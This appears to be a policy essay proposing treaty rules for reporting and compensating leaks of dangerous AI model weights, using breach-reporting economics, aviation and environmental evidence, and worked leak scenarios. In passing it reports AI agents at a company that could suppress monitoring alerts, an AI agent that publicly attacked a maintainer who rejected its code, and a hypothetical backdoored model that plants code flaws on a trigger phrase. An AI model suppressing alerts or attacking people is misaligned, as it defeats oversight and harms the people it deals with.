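*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models companies that must report security breaches to a regulator. A company caught hiding a breach pays the cost of disclosure plus a sanction. It reports only if the chance of an audit is at least the disclosure cost divided by the sum of the disclosure cost and the sanction, so without audits no sanction is large enough to make reporting worthwhile. With a disclosure cost of 40 and a sanction of 60, the minimum chance is 0.4, as before. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator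 has to audit half of all companies. In Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, that would have meant over 40,000 audits.

There would be few enough permitted facilities for inspectors to visit them all, but inspectors can easily miss a copied file. If they visited each facility every year and had a 30 percent chance of noticing that a copy had left, inspections alone would make q about 0.3. That is enough to prompt a report that costs 10, but not one that costs 40.

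Laube and Böhme add that an audit cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. A heavier penalty for failing to report a breach would therefore also fall on honest laboratories with poor alarms.

Compensation makes reporting less attractive. Suppose a state that reports a leak loses 10 through embarrassment and lost business, and must also pay victims 30. R, its loss from reporting, rises to 40. If S, its loss from being caught concealing the leak, stays at 100, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If a state caught concealing a leak also owes the 30, S becomes 130 and the threshold is 40/130, or about 0.31, which is still about three times the threshold without compensation.

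A fund can reverse the effect. If it pays the 30 for states that report on time, and states that conceal must pay it themselves, R falls back to 10 and S stays at 130. The threshold is then about 0.08, lower than if nobody owed compensation.

### The cost of cheap reports

If a leak costs the host less, the host also gains less by preventing one. Suppose q is 0.5 and S is 100, so that concealment costs 50 on average. The state would then report a leak whether R is 40 or 10, since both are below 50. Now suppose a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 10 percent to 5 percent. With R at 40, the safeguard saves the state 0.05 × 40, or 2 a year. With R at 10, it saves only 0.5. If the safeguard costs 1 a year, the state buys it only when R is 40.

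Penalising carelessness separately would be more practical than trying to set R just below q × S. Setting R at 49 in this example would, in theory, get leaks reported and keep nearly all of the incentive to take care, but nobody knows q, and drafters do not control most of R. If inspectors can suspend a permit over an unguarded server before anything has leaked, the state has a reason to fix the server however small R is.

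OpenAI's experience shows how the consequences of disclosure can grow. Two weeks after the company named its models as the attackers, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that, on facts already public, it might have violated state and federal law. Fortune (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. California sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants it to give up profits from practices the state considers risky. The complaint cites problems that OpenAI itself had published in the autumn, including agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less.

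*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give details of them all. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The case is a poor test of whether high costs discourage disclosure, because Hugging Face was already tracing the attack and OpenAI had little chance of hiding its part. Companies with a better chance of hiding their role may behave differently.

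### Evidence from pilots, companies and polluters

Air traffic controllers and others in Danish aviation reported more incidents after a 2001 law protected them from punishment. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law also made reporting compulsory, so an earlier episode is better evidence about leniency. In 1997, when reporting was still voluntary, freedom-of-information rules forced the Danish authority to reveal what was in its reports. Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007) recounts that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

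The extra reports may also have made flying safer. They drew attention to private pilots entering runways without permission, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, the yearly count peaked at 52 in 2003 and fell to 9 in 2006. The authority still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year during those years, so pilots had probably not just stopped reporting.

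SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that Danish law gives people immunity only if they report within 72 hours, and that gross negligence, sabotage and substance abuse are not covered. This is close to the notice rule, but nobody can guarantee a government lenient treatment from its neighbours and the press in the way a parliament can guarantee a pilot immunity.

Companies that suffer cyberattacks face a choice more like a government's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) summarises a study of attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Share prices fell by 0.72 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 percent in the month after outsiders exposed one that it had hidden. Using these figures for R and S would give a threshold of about 0.2. The true threshold for the hidden attacks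 was probably higher, because they were more severe and would also have cost more to disclose.

The researchers suspect that companies stay silent because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. They still recommend tighter disclosure rules. Even when companies do report breaches, the news comes out slowly. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* says that 90 percent of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people came out within a year, while larger ones took up to 18 months to reach a similar level.

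Strictness seems to encourage care, as the safeguard example predicts. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) found that policies that raise the cost of a data breach reduce a company's later breaches by up to 50 percent. But researchers can count only the breaches they hear about, and some companies facing heavy sanctions may have had just as many breaches and hidden more of them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to come forward if inspectors had visited recently. Earlier research on the programme found no such link, but did find that companies used the offer more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. Reduced penalties may therefore be better at getting companies to report minor violations than serious ones.

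Past conduct also matters. Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that facilities that promised to police themselves later had fewer accidental toxic releases, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. This is a good reason to treat a host's first reported leak more leniently than its third.

### What the formula leaves out

When a model leaks, an engineer has to tell a manager, the company has to tell a ministry, and the ministry has to tell other countries. Each of them has something different to lose. A government might be eager to report a leak but never learn of it because an engineer was afraid of being fired. The formula leaves this out because it treats the state as one person who knows about the leak.

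The chance of discovery also varies with the kind of leak. A model on a public file-sharing network will be found within days, so concealing the leak is pointless. A foreign intelligence service that steals a copy will keep quiet about it, so the chance of discovery, q, may be close to zero. Governments that weighed only their expected losses would therefore be least likely to report thefts by the most capable thieves.

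If the model was undeclared, reporting the leak would mean admitting a breach, which might raise R to 90. The state would then report only if the chance of discovery was above 0.9. S also differs between countries, because a powerful state may expect its partners to complain and then carry on as before.

The formula omits some reasons a state might report, which makes it too pessimistic. A state that reports may get help finding the thief, and it may want other states to warn it in return. Its officials may also want to protect people in other countries.

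### Five questions, in order

The evidence supports a mixture of the three rules. The strict rule suits undeclared models, because a host can always avoid that breach by declaring them. The care rule suits leaks of declared models, provided that the agreement lists the safeguards. Late or false notice should be a breach in every case, and a host that reports a careless leak promptly should face lighter consequences than one that does not. A panel could classify a leak by asking:

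1. Had the host declared the model? If not, the host is in breach, however well the laboratory guarded it.
2. Was the work within the permit? If the ministry approved or knowingly tolerated work outside it, the host is in breach. If the laboratory hid the work from the ministry, the panel should ask whether proper supervision would have found it.
3. Did the host take the required care? The panel compares the safeguards in place before the leak with the agreed list. In a government laboratory, the staff's own lapses count as the state's.
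4. Was the notice on time and true? If not, this is a separate breach, even if the leak was an accident.
5. Has it happened before? A similar earlier leak does not prove a breach, but the host should have to show what it changed afterwards. If it changed nothing, it loses any leniency.

The panel should answer all five questions, because a breach on one does not excuse a breach on another. It could answer the first from a register within hours and the fourth from two timestamps. The question about care might take months, so victims should not have to wait for that answer before they are paid.

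Suppose a private laboratory holds a declared model with 7 billion weights, trained to plant flaws in code when it sees a certain phrase. Intruders get in through a previously unknown vulnerability in storage software. An alarm on outgoing data goes off at two in the morning, but the file is only 14 gigabytes, so the transfer has already finished. The government notifies the other parties 18 hours later and tells them the trigger phrase. Inspectors had found an overdue software update on a different machine that spring, and the laboratory installed it within a week.

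The model was declared, the work was within the permit, and the notice was on time. The overdue update, which an injured state would point to, had nothing to do with the theft, and all the listed safeguards were in place. There had been no earlier leak. This is an accident, and victims should be compensated without any finding against the host. If intruders took another model by the same route a year later, the host would find the fifth question much harder to answer.

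Suppose a company holds a declared 70-billion-weight model that can attack power grids. The permit requires it to stay on machines with no outside connection, but a ministry official has sent a letter approving a temporary link. On 1 March the whole model, 140 gigabytes, leaves through the link. Company staff see the transfer the next day and tell the ministry on 3 March. The ministry notifies the other parties on 12 March and describes a "possible configuration error". In April an ally's armed forces turn out to be using the model. Two years earlier, a smaller model had reached the same country in a similar way.

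Declaring the model does not help this host. The official's letter shows that the state approved work outside the permit, and a required safeguard was missing. The host had 24 hours to give notice but was more than a week late, even counting from when the ministry heard of the leak, and it concealed that the whole model had leaked. The earlier transfer makes a staged leak plausible, but the panel would not have to prove one, because it could find the host in breach from the letter, the logs and the date on the notice.

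## A notification and liability clause for escaped models

A panel can fault a government for late notice only if the agreement says when notice is due. On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has published a deadline for using it or said which incidents it covers.

### What the United States and China agreed

Each government described the channel in a single sentence. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council announced one "for AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two terms may mean the same thing, but an official who wanted to keep quiet about a small research model could argue that it isn't superintelligent, so the channel doesn't cover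 it.

The original American proposal did have a threshold. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the two countries tell each other about incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The sentences published after the summit omit the threshold. The summit also ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. A government that left the channel unused would therefore probably not be breaking a legal obligation.

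On 10 November, Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, follow-up talks were still expected that month, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

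Staffing matters because earlier lines of communication between the two countries have failed. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants named contact points, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the plan also lacks a role for private companies. That gap is serious because a company's staff will usually learn of a leak before any official does.

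### A draft treaty with no article on leaks

A treaty could supply the missing rules, but one detailed draft does not cover leaked weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. A council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body that implements the agreement.

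The draft regulates chips much more strictly than model weights. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. No similar rules apply to weights. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the technical body must maintain "robust security practices", but a laboratory has no duty to guard its weights or report their theft. The technical body can also demand copies of any model in a monitored training run. It would then hold weights from many countries, and a leak from its servers would not clearly be any state's responsibility.

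The draft agreement permits some research, so hazardous research models could exist lawfully under it. The technical body may allow exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the limit on training, and it sorts restricted research into a banned class and a controlled class that governments must monitor.

Scher and colleagues probably left out leaks because they hoped to stop dangerous models from being trained at all. They acknowledge that a model able to cause a catastrophe when run would need controls on use as well as on training. Setting leaks aside was reasonable in 2025, but after the break-ins of July 2026, an agreement would have to start with the dangerous weights already on laboratories' servers.

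Article IX comes closest to a rule on leaks. It requires each party to build secure means of reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" in restricted research. The commentary suggests copying American procedures for spills of classified information, which occur when secrets end up on a computer not cleared to hold them. A leaked model is much like such a spill, so a laboratory could sensibly start with those procedures.

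The clause below is meant to fill these gaps. In its numbered paragraphs, quotation marks show words taken from existing texts. The rest of the wording is proposed here, though some of the rules come from older treaties and laws, as noted alongside each paragraph.

### The trigger

Drafters can require notice after harm occurs, after proof that a copy has left the facility, or on suspicion of a leak. California's law requires it only after death or injury, which may come long after a theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls for action before harm occurs. Its framework uses eight criteria to sort AI incidents into three groups: "escalate", where countries must co-ordinate a response; "alert", where they should share information or offer support; and "discard", where no international response is needed. A theft of model weights or a developer's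 loss of control over a model falls immediately under "escalate".

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify early escalation by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A weight theft often meets all three. They note that a developer that detects the loss of its weights is unlikely to see what happens afterwards. The same reasoning underlies the short list of diseases that governments must always report to the World Health Organization (WHO).

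Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten incidents. For each, they asked whether it would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied some of the facts to see when the answer would change. Five incidents would have triggered escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool. Two would have triggered an alert. One of these involved an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, which resembles the worst run in the British government's tests. They discarded the other three, among them a military targeting system that fell outside the framework's scope.

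None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, so the test gives no direct evidence that the rule on thefts would work. The researchers chose the cases to cover different risks and applied their own criteria. They accept that other assessors might have judged differently. They worked from the law as it stood in April 2026, before the July attacks.

A harder problem is that the rule works only if somebody knows about the theft. Gomez and colleagues stress that a trigger is useless without the data to operate it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The clause therefore has to rely on signs a laboratory can detect, such as an unexplained transfer or an intruder on the server that holds the model.

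> **1.** A party shall give notice when (a) any weights of a listed model have left, or may have left, a permitted facility without authority; (b) an intruder has reached a system that holds such weights; or (c) a model under test has affected a person or system outside the test. This duty applies "irrespective of origin or source", and whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

The quoted words come from Article 7 of the International Health Regulations. The idea of acting before harm occurs comes from Gomez and colleagues, but the duty to report an intruder who may have taken nothing is new. The paragraph has no exception for military models.

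### The deadline

Existing deadlines range from "forthwith" to more than a year:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could matter to another state | "Forthwith" | International Atomic Energy Agency and states at risk |
| International Health Regulations | The end of an assessment that may take 48 hours | 24 hours | WHO |
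| The same, when WHO asks about a report | WHO's request | 24 hours | WHO |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Confirmation of the disease | 24 hours | World Organisation for Animal Health |
| Listed germs in American laboratories | Discovery of a theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a full report in 7 days | Federal regulators |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State offices |
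| EU Code of Practice, stolen weights | The company learns that its model is involved | 5 days | AI Office |
| California's AI law | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Biological weapons declarations | The end of the calendar year | Until 15 April | Other parties, through a UN office |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, for answering a complaint | The complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The party that complained |
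| US–China channel | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Two of the 24-hour rules start only when officials have finished assessing or confirming something, and by then a leaked file could be anywhere.

A clock that starts at the first alarm avoids that delay, but laboratories might respond by making their alarms less sensitive. The agreement would have to specify the alarm settings, and inspectors would have to test them.

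Such a rule would also produce many false alarms. If 20 facilities each had two unexplained transfers a month, they would send 480 alerts a year, or more than one a day. One international office could check that many, but a hundred foreign ministries would soon stop reading them. It makes sense to send the first alert only to the office, and to tell every government if no innocent explanation is found within a day.

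> **2.** The deadlines run from the first alarm in a log that staff cannot edit, or from the first report by staff or an outsider, whichever is earlier. The facility shall alert its own government and the international body at the same time, within 2 hours. The government shall notify all parties within 24 hours, unless it has shown the body that the alarm was false. It shall send a full report within 7 days and a final one within 30.

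The seven-day report comes from the American rules on germs. The other deadlines are new, as is direct reporting from a company to an international body. Governments may dislike direct reporting, since most prefer to approve information before it goes abroad. But the first alert needs only a register number, a time and an amount of data, and a ministry that had to approve it overnight on a weekend would probably miss the deadline.

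### What to tell whom

A notice that helps defenders can also help people who want the model, because they learn from it that a copy is loose and worth having. If the notice includes the hash, a short code that identifies an exact file, hosting companies can block the file, but a buyer on a criminal forum can use the code to tell the real model from fakes. If the notice includes the copy's location, some of the governments that receive it may try to reach the copy before the police do.

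How much of this risk is avoidable depends on the model. Hospitals threatened by a hacking model mostly need to know which software to update, and a notice can include that without naming the model. If no update exists yet, even naming the software would show attackers where to look, so the software's maker should be notified first. People who may be running a model with a planted trigger need its name and hash, because they cannot remove it otherwise. For a model that gives advice on growing pathogens, ordinary defenders can do very little with the details, but the body could privately ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more strictly.

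Timing matters as much as content. Suppose a thief holds the only copy, and quiet police work has a chance p of recovering it. If it fails, an unwarned world suffers damage of 100. A public warning cuts the damage to 60 but also halves the chance of recovery, because the thief hurries to sell. Secrecy is then better only if

(1 − p) × 100 < (1 − p/2) × 60

which is true when p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The police will seldom have such good odds, and the odds get worse every hour. These figures are invented, but they suggest that secrecy deserves a short trial and no more. Once the file is on a public network, p is close to zero and there is nothing left to protect by staying silent.

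> **3.** The notice to all parties shall describe what the model can do, how many copies may be outside the facility, and what defenders should check. The government shall give the hash and location of any copy only to the international body and to those who can act on them. It shall warn the public after 72 hours, or as soon as anyone posts the weights openly.

Information sent to a hundred governments won't stay secret for long, so officials should write the notice to all parties as if it will be published. The list of contents follows the nuclear convention, but splitting the notice into an open part and a restricted part is new.

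### Helping to contain the copies

The host state can rarely remove a copy on its own, because the server holding it is likely to be in another country. A second nuclear treaty of 1986 allows a state to ask others for assistance after an accident, but a state that receives a request only has to say promptly whether it can help. That duty would be too weak for an escaped model, because anyone can copy the file in minutes.

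> **4.** Each party shall have the power to order the removal of a leaked listed model, and shall exercise that power within 6 hours of learning that a file on its territory matches the hash. That party shall preserve the server's logs for the host state. No party shall keep, use or pass on a leaked model.

This paragraph is new. It covers only exact copies, because an altered copy no longer matches the hash. It also doesn't require hosting companies to search their customers' private files. Some copies would go undetected as a result, but a treaty requiring such searches would meet strong opposition on privacy grounds, and thieves could defeat the searches by encrypting the file.

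### One model, three states

Suppose an American company trains a hazardous model and sends a copy to a permitted facility in Britain. A researcher in Canada works on the copy through an approved connection. Intruders break into the researcher's computer and use it to steal the weights. Each government could reasonably expect one of the others to send the notice.

Scher and colleagues considered a similar arrangement, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. This works for a ban, because all three states can forbid the same thing, but less well for a notice, because three duties may produce three conflicting notices, or none if each government waits for the others.

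The weights got out in Canada, so Canadian officials can reach the evidence first, but they may not know what the file was. American officials know the model best but may not hear of the theft for days. Britain issued the permit, holds the register entry and receives the facility's alarms, so it is the best choice to send the notice, though the other two countries still have work to do.

> **5.** The state whose permit covers the copy shall send the notices. Any other party that learns of the leak shall alert the international body within 2 hours, and may not assume that somebody else has done so. The developer's state shall supply a description of the model within 24 hours of a request. A permit shall list every place from which anyone can access the weights, and the state where each place is located shall agree in writing to supervise it.

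Under the last sentence, Canada cannot claim it did not know about the connection. If Canada were outside the agreement, Britain could not list the computer, and if Britain allowed the connection anyway, it would be responsible for whatever went wrong there. If the technical body lost a copy, it would follow the same timetable as a state.

In the same case, the British facility should pay first, because it decided who could reach the weights and from where. The states can settle their shares afterwards. If the developer's state always paid, American companies would stop lending models to foreign researchers, and safety testing would suffer. Charging only the state where the thief got in would encourage facilities to put their weakest connections abroad. If nobody can tell which facility's copy leaked, all the facilities that held one should share the cost, as states do after a joint satellite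 launch.

### Who pays

Compensation could come from the state, as in space law, from the facility and its insurer, as in nuclear law, or from a common fund. The clause uses all three because victims need money quickly, facilities need a reason to be careful, and governments need a reason to report.

> **6.** A common fund shall pay victims of a leak without requiring proof of fault, and shall recover what it pays from the facility's compulsory insurance. If the insurance runs out, the fund shall bear the remainder. A state that gave late or false notice shall repay that remainder in full. A state that met the deadlines but failed to keep a listed safeguard shall repay half of it. If several states must repay, the panel shall divide the amount among them.

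Compulsory insurance and payment without fault come from nuclear law, but the scale of repayments is new. Under it, a careless government is better off if it reports on time but still pays for its carelessness. The figure of one half is a guess, and negotiators might prefer a third or two thirds.

The agreement would also have to list the losses the fund covers, including stolen money, damaged data and a capped amount for precautions. Victims would have to show that the leaked model made the attack materially easier. They could claim for as long as the newer nuclear rules allow.

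### Who decides

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They shortened the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention because events move faster in AI. If the explanation fails, the council decides by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. The available penalties run from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, military action, but they don't include compensation for victims. They are better suited to a deliberate violation, such as a state racing to build superintelligence, than to an accidental leak from a laboratory that missed a software update.

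A small standing panel could work within days on the simpler questions. Courts are slower, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

> **7.** A party shall acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within 5 days. A panel of five, none of them a national of a state concerned, shall decide within 7 days of the answer whether notice was late, and within 180 days whether a safeguard was missing. Its decisions bind the parties.

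The first sentence comes from Scher and colleagues, and the rest is new. Great powers may well refuse to accept the last sentence. In that case, the panel's findings could bind only the fund. The fund would pay victims, but a powerful state could refuse to reimburse it. Other parties could respond by refusing to lend models to that state's facilities until it paid.

### A leak from hour 0 to day 30

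In the earlier example, a British facility holds an American model that a Canadian researcher uses. The model has 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes and is good at breaking into hospital networks. The facility has $100 million of insurance. Brazil and the Netherlands have also joined the agreement.

| Time | Event | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An alarm records 140 gigabytes leaving the Canadian computer | | |
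| Hour 2 | The facility cannot explain the transfer | Facility to the British government and the international body | |
| Hour 4 | Canada secures the computer and its logs | Body asks the United States for a description of the model | |
| Hour 10 | The logs lead to a rented server in the Netherlands | Body sends the hash and the address to the Dutch government | |
| Hour 15 | The Dutch take the server offline, but somebody has already downloaded a copy | Dutch government to Britain and the body | |
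| Hour 22 | Britain tells other governments which hospital software to check | Britain to all parties | |
| Hour 26 | American experts list the model's abilities | United States to the body | |
| Hour 72 | The missing copy has not turned up | Britain to the public, without the hash | |
| Day 7 | Investigators find that the Canadian computer lacked a required update | Britain's full report | |
| Day 9 | Criminals shut down a Brazilian hospital group, which loses $60 million | Brazil to the body | |
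| Day 14 | 1,200 hospitals have sent bills of $50,000 each for network checks | | Fund pays $60 million |
| Day 24 | Police find the watermarked model on the criminals' server | Brazil to Britain and the body | Fund advances the hospital group $30 million |
| Day 28 | Another 800 hospitals send the same bill | | Fund pays $40 million |
| Day 30 | The investigation closes | Britain's final report | Insurer pays the fund $100 million |

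The theft takes less than 12 minutes at 200 megabytes a second, so no notice could have stopped it. But the warning at hour 22 reaches hospitals more than a week before the attack, and the hospitals that act on it are safer.

By day 30 the fund has paid out $130 million and recovered $100 million. When the Brazilian group proves the rest of its loss, the fund pays another $30 million, which leaves it $60 million short. The panel later finds that Canada failed to keep a listed safeguard. Because every notice arrived on time, Canada repays half the shortfall, or $30 million, and Britain and the United States repay nothing. If Britain had not told the other parties until day 4, Britain and Canada would have had to repay the whole $60 million between them.

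Real claims would arrive more slowly, and thieves might leave fewer traces. If the thieves had rented a server in a country outside the agreement, the trail could have ended at hour 10. If the police had then found no watermarked copy, the Brazilian group could not have linked its loss to the leak. The 2,000 hospitals would still have received $100 million for their precautions.
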